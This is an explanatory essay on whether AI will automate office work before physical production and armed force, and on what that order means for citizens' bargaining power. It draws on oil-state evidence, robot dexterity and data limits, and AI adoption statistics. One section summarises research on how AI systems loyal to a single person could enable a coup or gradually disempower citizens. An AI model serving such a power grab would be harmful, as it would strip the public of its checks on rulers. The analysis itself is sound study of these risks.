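# The order in which AI automates office work, physical production and armed force

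## What is the predicted order of automation, and why would it matter to citizens?

A modern state depends on three broad kinds of work. Office work is whatever a person can do through a computer, such as keeping accounts, drafting contracts and managing staff. It includes public administration, such as assessing taxes and deciding benefit claims. Physical production means making, moving, building, repairing and growing things, done by workers such as welders, electricians, farm hands and warehouse pickers. Force is the work of soldiers, police officers, border guards and prison officers, through whom a state fights or compels obedience. Many jobs and organizations combine these kinds of work. A detective writes reports, and an army employs mechanics and payroll clerks.

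Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of office work, while robots still struggle with manual tasks that most people find easy. This contrast has led to a prediction that machines will take over administration first, factories and field work next, and armed force last. "The gap" is the time between cheap, broad automation of office work (cognitive automation) and cheap, broad automation of physical production (physical automation). Its length matters to citizens because rulers have needed people as officials, taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and being needed gives people bargaining power. If machines replace some of these groups years before others, citizens' bargaining power during those years will depend on who remains hard to replace.

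### The argument for offices first

The prediction rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Thinking has become cheap. AI systems do many reasoning and writing tasks for less than a person would charge.
2. Dexterity has not. Dexterity is the ability to handle varied objects with controlled motion and force, and it remains expensive to build into a machine.
3. Administration needs little dexterity.
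4. Physical production needs a great deal of it.
5. Coercion needs a great deal of it too. This is the most doubtful step.
6. Machines will therefore take over administration first.

The claim that AI can think cheaply is the easiest to support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, observes that AI typically costs far less per unit of output than the people it replaces on tasks it can already do, such as transcription, routine translation and one-off computer scripts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Binder defines as AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.) On dexterity, Stanford's Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists high costs, inefficient energy use and safety concerns as the limits on humanoid robots, which have roughly human bodies. Roboticists call the mismatch between machines' ability to reason and their ability to handle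 objects Moravec's paradox.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) expresses the argument as a growth model in which machines can take over each kind of task once the economy's computing power passes a threshold for that task. In one illustrative calibration, computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows at a rate of 0.2 a year, while physical work has a threshold of 10³⁰. Physical work can then be automated after ln(10³⁰ ÷ 10²²) ÷ 0.2, or about 92 years. Cognitive work, with a threshold only ten times the starting level, can be automated after about 11.5 years. In between, labour's share of income settles near one half, because people still do the physical tasks, and it later falls to zero. These dates depend on the assumed numbers, and doubling the growth rate would halve both waits. The calibration shows precisely how different thresholds produce a gap, but it isn't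 evidence that the gap will be eighty years.

Binder doubts the step about production. He argues that factories demand dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A machine with a drill mounted on its arm doesn't need to grip the drill or squeeze its trigger. He also argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and so could run a robot. On this view, physical automation follows soon after cognitive automation. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think instead that robotics looks farther off than AGI. They suggest that companies may keep paying people for manual labour while AI agents can do only virtual work. The two sides disagree about whether an AI with general reasoning could control a body with little extra work, or whether that would take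 years of further data, hardware and factory redesign.

Coercion fits the argument poorly because it includes two different activities. Custodial coercion means arresting, searching, guarding or moving a living person, which takes hands, judgement and physical restraint. Destructive coercion means killing, wounding or wrecking, and may require none of these, as with a flying bomb. Stanford's review describes military robots that support surveillance, resupply and armed precision strikes, as well as humanoid robots that cost too much for most uses. A government could plausibly automate a large part of its firepower before it can buy a robot that cleans a hospital ward.

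The argument also fails to show that armed force would be automated last. Even if every step were true, it would only put office work ahead of physical production and armed force, without ordering those two. Putting armed force last requires the further assumption that governments will hold back from handing weapons to machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but also expect competition between militaries to lead to rushed adoption.

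### Why rulers' need for people restrains them

The same three authors argue that even a dictator relies on others: military force requires personnel, government action requires civil servants, and economic output requires a broad workforce. Power is spread through society because each of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Someone who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade soldiers to join. AI systems loyal to a single person would remove the need to persuade anyone, and if the public then went on strike, the new ruler could use AI to replace the strikers too. The plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

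In a slower version of the argument, nobody plots to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep states responsive. The explicit way is through elections and public consultation. There is also implicit pressure, because states rely on citizens for labour, administration, taxes and military service, and so have reason to keep them educated, productive and reasonably content. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper argues that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. The security forces also restrain a government, because it cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits them, and because individual officers can disobey, as some officials and soldiers have done. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, elections might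 continue while states gradually lose these other reasons to respond to citizens.

Drago and Laine identify two incentives for powerful organisations to care about ordinary people. People yield a return, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. Drago and Laine also give an old example of military technology changing the balance of power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm much of the population, and massed infantry displaced the charioteers. Power spread out and economic inequality fell.

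All three works are mainly about a world in which AI can replace nearly everyone. Forethought, for instance, assumes AI systems that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. Their arguments therefore apply better to the end of the process than to the middle. When only some work has been automated, a ruler might no longer need clerks but still need electricians, or no longer need infantry but still need taxpayers. Citizens would have quite different means of resistance in each case.

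### The comparison with oil states

No country has yet automated away its need for citizens, so writers on the subject use a partial comparison, the rentier state, which gets more of its income from a resource such as oil than from taxing its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the absence of taxation weakens citizens' engagement in politics, while the oil money lets the government buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate."

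Drago and Laine propose watching for the change by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and their customers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from AI companies and their customers rose to levels like oil's in those two countries, governments would have less financial reason to invest in people.

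Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt provided welfare to keep the peace. Norway also did well, having built a stable democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would still lead rulers to provide welfare, since AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would give them less reason to fear one.

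A more serious objection is that oil may not cause authoritarian rule at all. Oil-rich countries could be autocratic for reasons that predate the oil, which simple comparisons between countries miss. To address this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their statistical models showed signs of a resource "blessing".

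Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data, which reach back to 1800, and found that the result depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate of producers with at least $500 of oil income per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to ownership. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits, but then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of existing studies and also found a nontrivial negative link between oil and democracy, which varied notably across regions and institutions.

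The analogy survives, I think it fair to say of the evidence, in a narrower form than the slogan about petrostates suggests.

 A resource weakens a ruler's dependence on citizens when the ruler actually collects the income, and institutions that already exist affect what happens next.

AI income may not reach governments as easily as oil income does. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models countries in the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation shifts income towards the source that is taxed less. In the benchmark scenario, further automation of the public sector raises fiscal pressure across the EU and in all but two member states, because the loss of tax base outweighs the savings. Foreign ownership of the new machines makes the problem worse. Such a government would lose taxpayers without gaining a new source of revenue comparable to oil, and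 might rely more on its remaining taxpayers. However, the model holds tax rules fixed, and governments can change them, much as oil producers rewrote their contracts in the 1970s.

### A simple measure of leverage

Being needed has never been enough by itself. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris's finding that almost all farming societies were rigidly hierarchical, and their rulers could not have eaten without peasants. What counts is whether a group can hurt a ruler by non-cooperation (refusing, delaying, leaking, striking or resigning when ordered to act) and how soon the ruler can find someone or something else to do the work. Leverage is the power a group has because others lose something by its refusal and cannot quickly replace it. A rough measure is:

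leverage = loss per week of refusal × weeks needed to replace those who refuse

The figures in this example are invented. A tax office employs 1,000 clerks. If they all refuse to work, the government loses $40 million a week, and it needs 25 weeks to hire and train replacements. The government installs an AI system that handles nine files in ten. It keeps 100 clerks for the rest and ten engineers to run the system. Crews who repair power lines work as before.

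| Who refuses | Loss per week | Weeks to replace | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clerks, before the system | $40 million | 25 | $1,000 million |
| 100 clerks, after the system | $4 million | 2 | $8 million |
| 10 engineers, after the system | $40 million | 15 | $600 million |
| Power-line crews, before and after | $60 million | 30 | $1,800 million |

The clerks have lost almost all their leverage. Much of it has passed to ten engineers, whom a ruler can pay generously, watch closely or choose for loyalty. The line crews keep all their leverage until automation of physical work catches up with that of office work.

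The measure assumes that losses stay the same each week and that strikers can hold out until their replacements arrive. If their savings would run out after four weeks, before replacements arrive, the calculation should use four weeks. The measure also ignores fear, because workers who expect prison may never strike, however large the total losses they could cause.

### Capability, use and the people who remain

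Forecasts about automation often combine three questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether organisations use it for that task, and how many people the whole function still needs. The answers can differ widely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, the AI company Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of computer and mathematical tasks, while actual use affected 33 per cent.

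Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets scans, shows how far the number of people employed can depart from both AI's capability and its use. In 2016, according to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. He was partly right about capability, as AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published by Works in Progress, counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US regulator. But use lagged behind capability. The same article reports that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all in 2025, and that models could lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Demand for radiologists still rose, with American training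 programmes offering a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and average pay reaching $571,000.

Part of the reason is that radiologists spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that, the other 64 per cent, which includes talking to patients and teaching, would remain. If this remaining work grew in step with the number of scans, a little over 50 per cent more scans would require as many radiologists as before.

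Leverage depends most directly on how many people a function still needs and how hard they are to replace, so the number of tasks AI can perform is a poor guide to it. But AI can reduce leverage before anyone uses it. A tax office might have a tested AI system that it has never switched on because of a union agreement or inertia. Every clerk may still have a job, but a strike would give the government a reason to switch the system on, which might cut the time needed to replace the clerks from 25 weeks to two.

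## Why has machine dexterity lagged behind machine reasoning?

### Moravec's paradox

The prediction that office work will be automated first rests on a contrast that roboticists noticed decades ago. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. In Moravec's evolutionary explanation, summarised in Rickard's *Moravec's Paradox*, abstract reasoning is a recent development that sits on top of much older sensory and motor skills. Evolution has had far longer to refine balance and grasping, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* compares machines with organisms at different stages of evolution. It likens factory machinery without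 computers to a single-celled organism in flexibility and the best computer-controlled robots of the time to simple invertebrates, and predicts that a thousandfold rise in computing power would make reptile-like robots possible.

The paradox now holds for a narrower set of skills than Moravec named. AI systems recognise objects in photographs, and robots walk, run and do backflips, but handling objects has improved more slowly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged.

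The supply of suitable training examples explains this pattern better than the evolutionary age of each skill. Seeing and walking are ancient skills too, yet machines have learned much of both. Engineers could find text and pictures on the internet and generate walking practice in simulators, but neither source has helped as much with hand skills.

### The shortage of movement data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would read about 13 trillion words in that time.

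Robots need a different kind of data, which pairs video with the motor commands that produced each movement. The internet contains almost none of it. Companies make it by teleoperation, in which a person remotely steers a robot through a task such as folding a towel, again and again, while a computer logs the camera images and the position of every joint. Eight hours of this work produces only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). As of August 2025, the largest reported dataset held about one year of recordings.

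Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can take on new physical tasks without re-engineering for each, will arrive in 100,000 years. That assumes nobody adds robots. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, and a fleet divides the work:

| Robots recording | Hours each per year | Years to record 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 (one shift) | 438 |
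| 10,000 | 2,000 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 (nearly non-stop) | 11 |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 1.1 |

At an assumed $20 an hour, operators' wages would total about $17.5 billion, whatever the size of the fleet. That makes the obstacle a matter of cost and organisation more than a fundamental limit. Data collection has already sped up. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement, or about 11 years, though Goldberg's total is still nearly 9,000 times as much.

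Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. Goldberg suspects that robots will need more data than language models did, because physical work is more complex. But most current robot models start from a vision-language model that has already learned from the internet what a fridge is and what people do with one. The variety of the data matters as much as the number of hours. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. That data is excellent for training robots to handle parcels but much less useful for training them to wire a house.

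Video of people is a plentiful source of training data, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube alone, but a flat image doesn't record exactly where each finger went in three dimensions, and software that reconstructs the movement makes errors too large for precise work. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but handling an object depends on small changes in contact, friction and the shape of soft materials, which engineers struggle to measure and model. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

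Recordings of people have since proved more useful than this account suggests. In September 2026 the robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoids in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), reports that Figure kept the task-specific data, model design, training method and evaluation the same, and changed only whether the model first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour. With that training, success rose from under 10 per cent to 56 per cent. Figure also used half as much task-specific data as for its previous model. The robots did familiar chores in the new homes, with new objects, so human recordings replaced part of the robot data and some robot data was still needed.

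### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that training robots on more video won't help if cameras never capture the crucial information. Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several families of industrial robot, calls it "pure fantasy" that humanoids will match human workers at manual tasks within decades.

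The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that fire when pressure on the skin begins or ends. About 1,000 are in each fingertip. The four types differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some respond to stretching of the skin, for example, and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Separate sensors in the muscles and tendons register force. Brooks describes an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

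Brooks adds that when learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, engineers had already worked out how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs to understand speech. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. A model trained on video alone therefore gets data on how the fingers move but not on what made them move that way. Brooks also doubts that dexterity is a direct mapping from what the sensors register to what the hand does next. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

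The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws, because the woman did light the match. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, so she had more sensory feedback than most robots have.

Later results only partly support Brooks. He cited fifteen challenges for humanoids devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Three months later Physical Intelligence, a company that develops control models for robots, announced that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks by training its latest model further on them. Damon Binder writes that the company demonstrated most of the tasks on Holson's list with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Touch was evidently less necessary for those tasks than Brooks supposed. Holson then published a harder list, which robots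 had not completed when Binder wrote.

Touch sensors are improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robotic hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 tactile sensors in each fingertip, close to the human number. Sharpa says the hand can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, roughly the weight of half a gram. Training data is harder to obtain, because past video contains no touch readings. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried attaching a sensor-covered robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand, so that it records contact while the person works. Each hour of this data again takes an hour of somebody's time.

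### Slow models and fast controllers

Even a model trained on plenty of data can be too slow to control a robot by itself. Large models take a while to process each new image, but a robot that begins to tip over needs a correction at once. Engineers therefore pair a slow model, which decides what to do, with a fast controller that corrects the robot's movements.

*CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoids, shows the division. The large model plans 1.6 seconds at a time, setting target angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a heading. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, turns these coarse targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

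The large model in such a system is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Among the newest is Google DeepMind's, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced in November. Physical Intelligence has published a detailed account of a slightly older one. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). When a person asks it to clean a kitchen, it works as follows:

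1. A planning model turns the request into the next small task, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see once that task is done. The picture supplies details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.
3. The main part of the model, with four billion parameters, takes in the current camera images, a compressed record of recent ones, the positions of the joints, the text and the generated picture. The prompt can also ask for speed, high quality and no mistakes.
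4. A smaller "action expert", with 860 million parameters, uses the main part's internal activity to produce a chunk, meaning a short sequence of motor commands.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

Training adjusts the parameters so that the movements in the recordings become as probable as possible, given what the robot's sensors registered and what the prompt contained. Roughly, it maximises the average of

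log P(next chunk of actions | recent observations, prompt)

The action expert learns a range of possible movements and generates one of them, because the recordings can disagree. If half the operators reached round the left of a bottle and half round the right, a model that averaged their movements would drive the gripper into the bottle. Annotators also score each recording's quality from one to five and mark the mistakes, so that the model can learn from clumsy attempts and failures without copying them. This eases the data shortage because engineers can use recordings they would once have discarded.

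Ai and colleagues report that the model could fold a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never trained on laundry. It did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance new to it, when a person talked it through the steps. After the company trained the planning model on records of this coaching, the robot could do the job without a coach.

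Most businesses still can't give a robot model an unfamiliar job and leave it to work alone. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their own recordings and fine-tune the model for their robots. This takes less data and effort than it did recently, but someone still has to collect the recordings and check the results. An office, by contrast, can often give a language model a new task by typing a paragraph.

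### Wear, repair and battery life

A robot that folds a shirt perfectly may still be a poor worker if its fingers break. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Most robot hands are still parallel-jaw grippers, a mid-1960s design with two flat fingers that open and close. Schunk, a German supplier, sells more than a thousand varieties.

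Durability is also a problem for whole humanoid robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a hypothetical prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. The human body can also heal minor injuries such as a cut finger, whereas a worn elbow motor has to go back to the factory.

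Durability affects the economics of a robot more than small gains in skill do. If a hypothetical $20,000 robot works for 20,000 hours before it wears out, its purchase price comes to $1 an hour. If it lasts only 500 hours, the price is $40 an hour before electricity or a technician, and in many places a person would be cheaper.

Larger robots are also more dangerous. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks calculates that the energy in its movements rises at least as much. Today's walking humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each stumble, so a full-sized one that falls can hit a bystander very hard. Brooks advises people to keep three metres away, which makes it hard for such a robot to join a crew on a building site or help a patient out of bed.

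### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Humanoid robots do little useful work today, and how long the gap lasts depends partly on why. Progress in AI could make existing robots useful quickly if software is the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is hardware, even robots with very capable AI would need better hands, motors and batteries.

Binder thinks software is the main obstacle to machine dexterity. People already fly drones, drive machines and perform surgery from a distance, so operating equipment is a kind of remote work. People using unfamiliar controls become passable within hours and proficient within months. Binder therefore thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate robots.

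Much of this argument depends on the word "every". An AI that handled all of a ministry's paperwork but couldn't steer a crane wouldn't meet Binder's definition. Binder accepts that such a system is logically possible but considers it unlikely. AI has nonetheless advanced much further in office work than in controlling robots, which is some evidence that the two abilities can arrive years apart.

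Binder argues that crude hands are enough when the mind controlling them is good, and offers more direct evidence for this. If a person can steer a robot through a chore, the robot's body must be capable of that chore, whatever its software can do. Operators have used 1X's humanoid robot NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Binder also points to people who use split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give almost no sense of touch. Some of these people farm, weld and work in construction.

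Binder estimates that only about a third of the tasks in an economy built around heavy industry require movement and manual dexterity. Binder also guesses that if everything had to be automated at once with today's robot bodies, a few per cent of the work would be impossible, such as threading floppy cables or connecting parts by feel where no camera can see.

A reader had earlier made a similar argument to Brooks, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her life is remarkably independent, but her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. She couldn't reach into the inner pocket of a bag and pick out the right object by feel. Many people with no arms also live full lives, but they couldn't do factory jobs unless somebody restructured the work. The companies selling humanoids promise that no restructuring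 will be necessary.

Brooks denies that current training methods will give robots human dexterity in workplaces designed for people. Binder claims that a much more capable AI could do most of the work with cruder hands, partly by redesigning equipment to suit machines. Both could be right, in which case part of the gap would be the time it takes to rebuild factories, power lines and plumbing.

Lee's doubt that robots will soon be cheap and reliable is harder for Binder to answer. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. The prosthesis users provide little evidence about robots' cost or reliability, because each hook is attached to a body that heals itself and runs on food. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and Lee's opponent in the debate, leans towards Binder's view and thinks cognitive ability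 is the larger bottleneck, as it was for self-driving cars.

A fair test would compare three ways of doing the same job: a person using their bare hands, a practised operator controlling a robot, and an AI controlling the same robot. The times below are invented.

| Pattern of results | Bare hands | Operator through robot | AI through same robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is the obstacle | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
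| The body may be the obstacle | 1 minute | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

The second pattern is less conclusive. A fast operator proves that the robot's body is good enough, but a slow one could be held back by either the body or poor remote controls. Holson notes that operators usually get no feedback about force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them.

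For light housework, the results so far support Binder and Cotra. Figure's robots improved greatly when only the model's pre-training changed. The shirt-folding result suggests that software has begun to catch up with human operators, at least those who have not had time to practise. There is little evidence about heavier work. Binder observes that the recordings used to train robots contain few examples of tool use or forceful work, but can't tell whether this is because of the machines' limits or the researchers' interests.

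Settling Lee's point about durability would take a year or more of ordinary work by a large fleet of robots, rather than short demonstrations, with a count of breakdowns, spare parts and technicians' hours. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. Cotra wants to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time, and to know whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand.

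## How far ahead is office automation in practice?

By August 2026 nearly a third of American employees were using AI at work at least a few times a week. The best-documented humanoid robots were still in pilot projects, working at one or two stations in a car factory. Office work is clearly ahead in how much AI is used. But use can rise a long way before an employer needs fewer people, so the number of tasks AI does and the number of jobs it removes need separate evidence.

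### What AI agents finish unaided

AI companies offer a preview of heavily automated office work, because their staff get the newest models first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in November and measures how far the company's researchers rely on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps towards a goal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how many delegated tasks the agents completed with nobody stepping in:

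| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from better delegation, as researchers handed over a different mix of tasks in October and may have learned which ones agents could manage. The percentages also leave out tasks researchers never thought worth delegating, so agents weren't doing 46 per cent of OpenAI's research.

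AI agents' results varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

OpenAI's agents do a lot of work, whatever its quality. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that such figures measure how much work people hand over, not how many staff the agents could replace. The work can also be expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate.

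The researchers gave mixed answers about how far agents could replace colleagues. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, however, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor.

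Anthropic uses a looser measure. It estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, so the figure describes delegation more than full cognitive automation. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself.

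### How widely ordinary workplaces use AI

Most employers are far behind these companies. The US government surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent used it from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the share had reached a quarter by December 2026 and was above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

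A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by employment, using a special set of questions from the same survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, but those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. Most adopters (57 per cent) used AI in no more than three functions, most often in sales and marketing.

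The polling company Gallup asks employees instead, through web surveys of a random sample of working adults. In August 2026, 53 per cent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day. Daily use was 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services, compared with 8 to 17 per cent in the other seven industries.

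These employee figures are higher than the business figures partly because some workers use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, as the Census working paper found. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a user in Gallup's poll while the firm counts as a non-user in the government's survey.

The amount of work people hand over to AI is a better guide to automation than the number of people who use it. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among those with jobs, 55 per cent used AI for work less than once a month. Another 9 per cent said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the reported hours saved. The savings are self-reported, and workers may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. Even so, an average across all employees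 seems to hide a minority whose jobs have changed a good deal.

For most users, AI has sped up parts of an existing job. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or how hard they had to think. In organisations that had introduced AI, 65 per cent of employees said in May that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

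### From saved hours to lost jobs

If five people on a team each save eight hours in a 40-hour week, together they save one person's full working week, but each still has four days of work to do. It is easier for their employer to wait until somebody leaves and not fill the vacancy than to dismiss one of them. If AI were reducing the need for office workers in this way, the first sign would be weaker hiring, and people looking for their first job would be most affected.

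Two thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census working paper used AI only to help people with their tasks, and just 2 per cent of firms reported that it had reduced employment. Firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in it were more likely to report reductions. Wider use by individual workers had no significant link with reductions after controlling for those two factors. Reductions may therefore be rare so far because adoption is shallow, in which case they would be a poor guide to what happens when firms reorganise around AI.

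The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll provider. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

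Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The paper reports a gap of 19 per cent, meaning that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations ended 19 per cent below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

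The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people; there is little sign that more of them left. It appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment held steady or rose. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, and it is harder to explain by high interest rates or remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. The employment gap for young workers shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and some of it predates ChatGPT. The payroll records overrepresent large employers and AI-exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar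 and Chen (2026) add that the payroll and survey data disagree mainly in education, health care and public administration. The payroll study is therefore a weak basis for claims about government offices.

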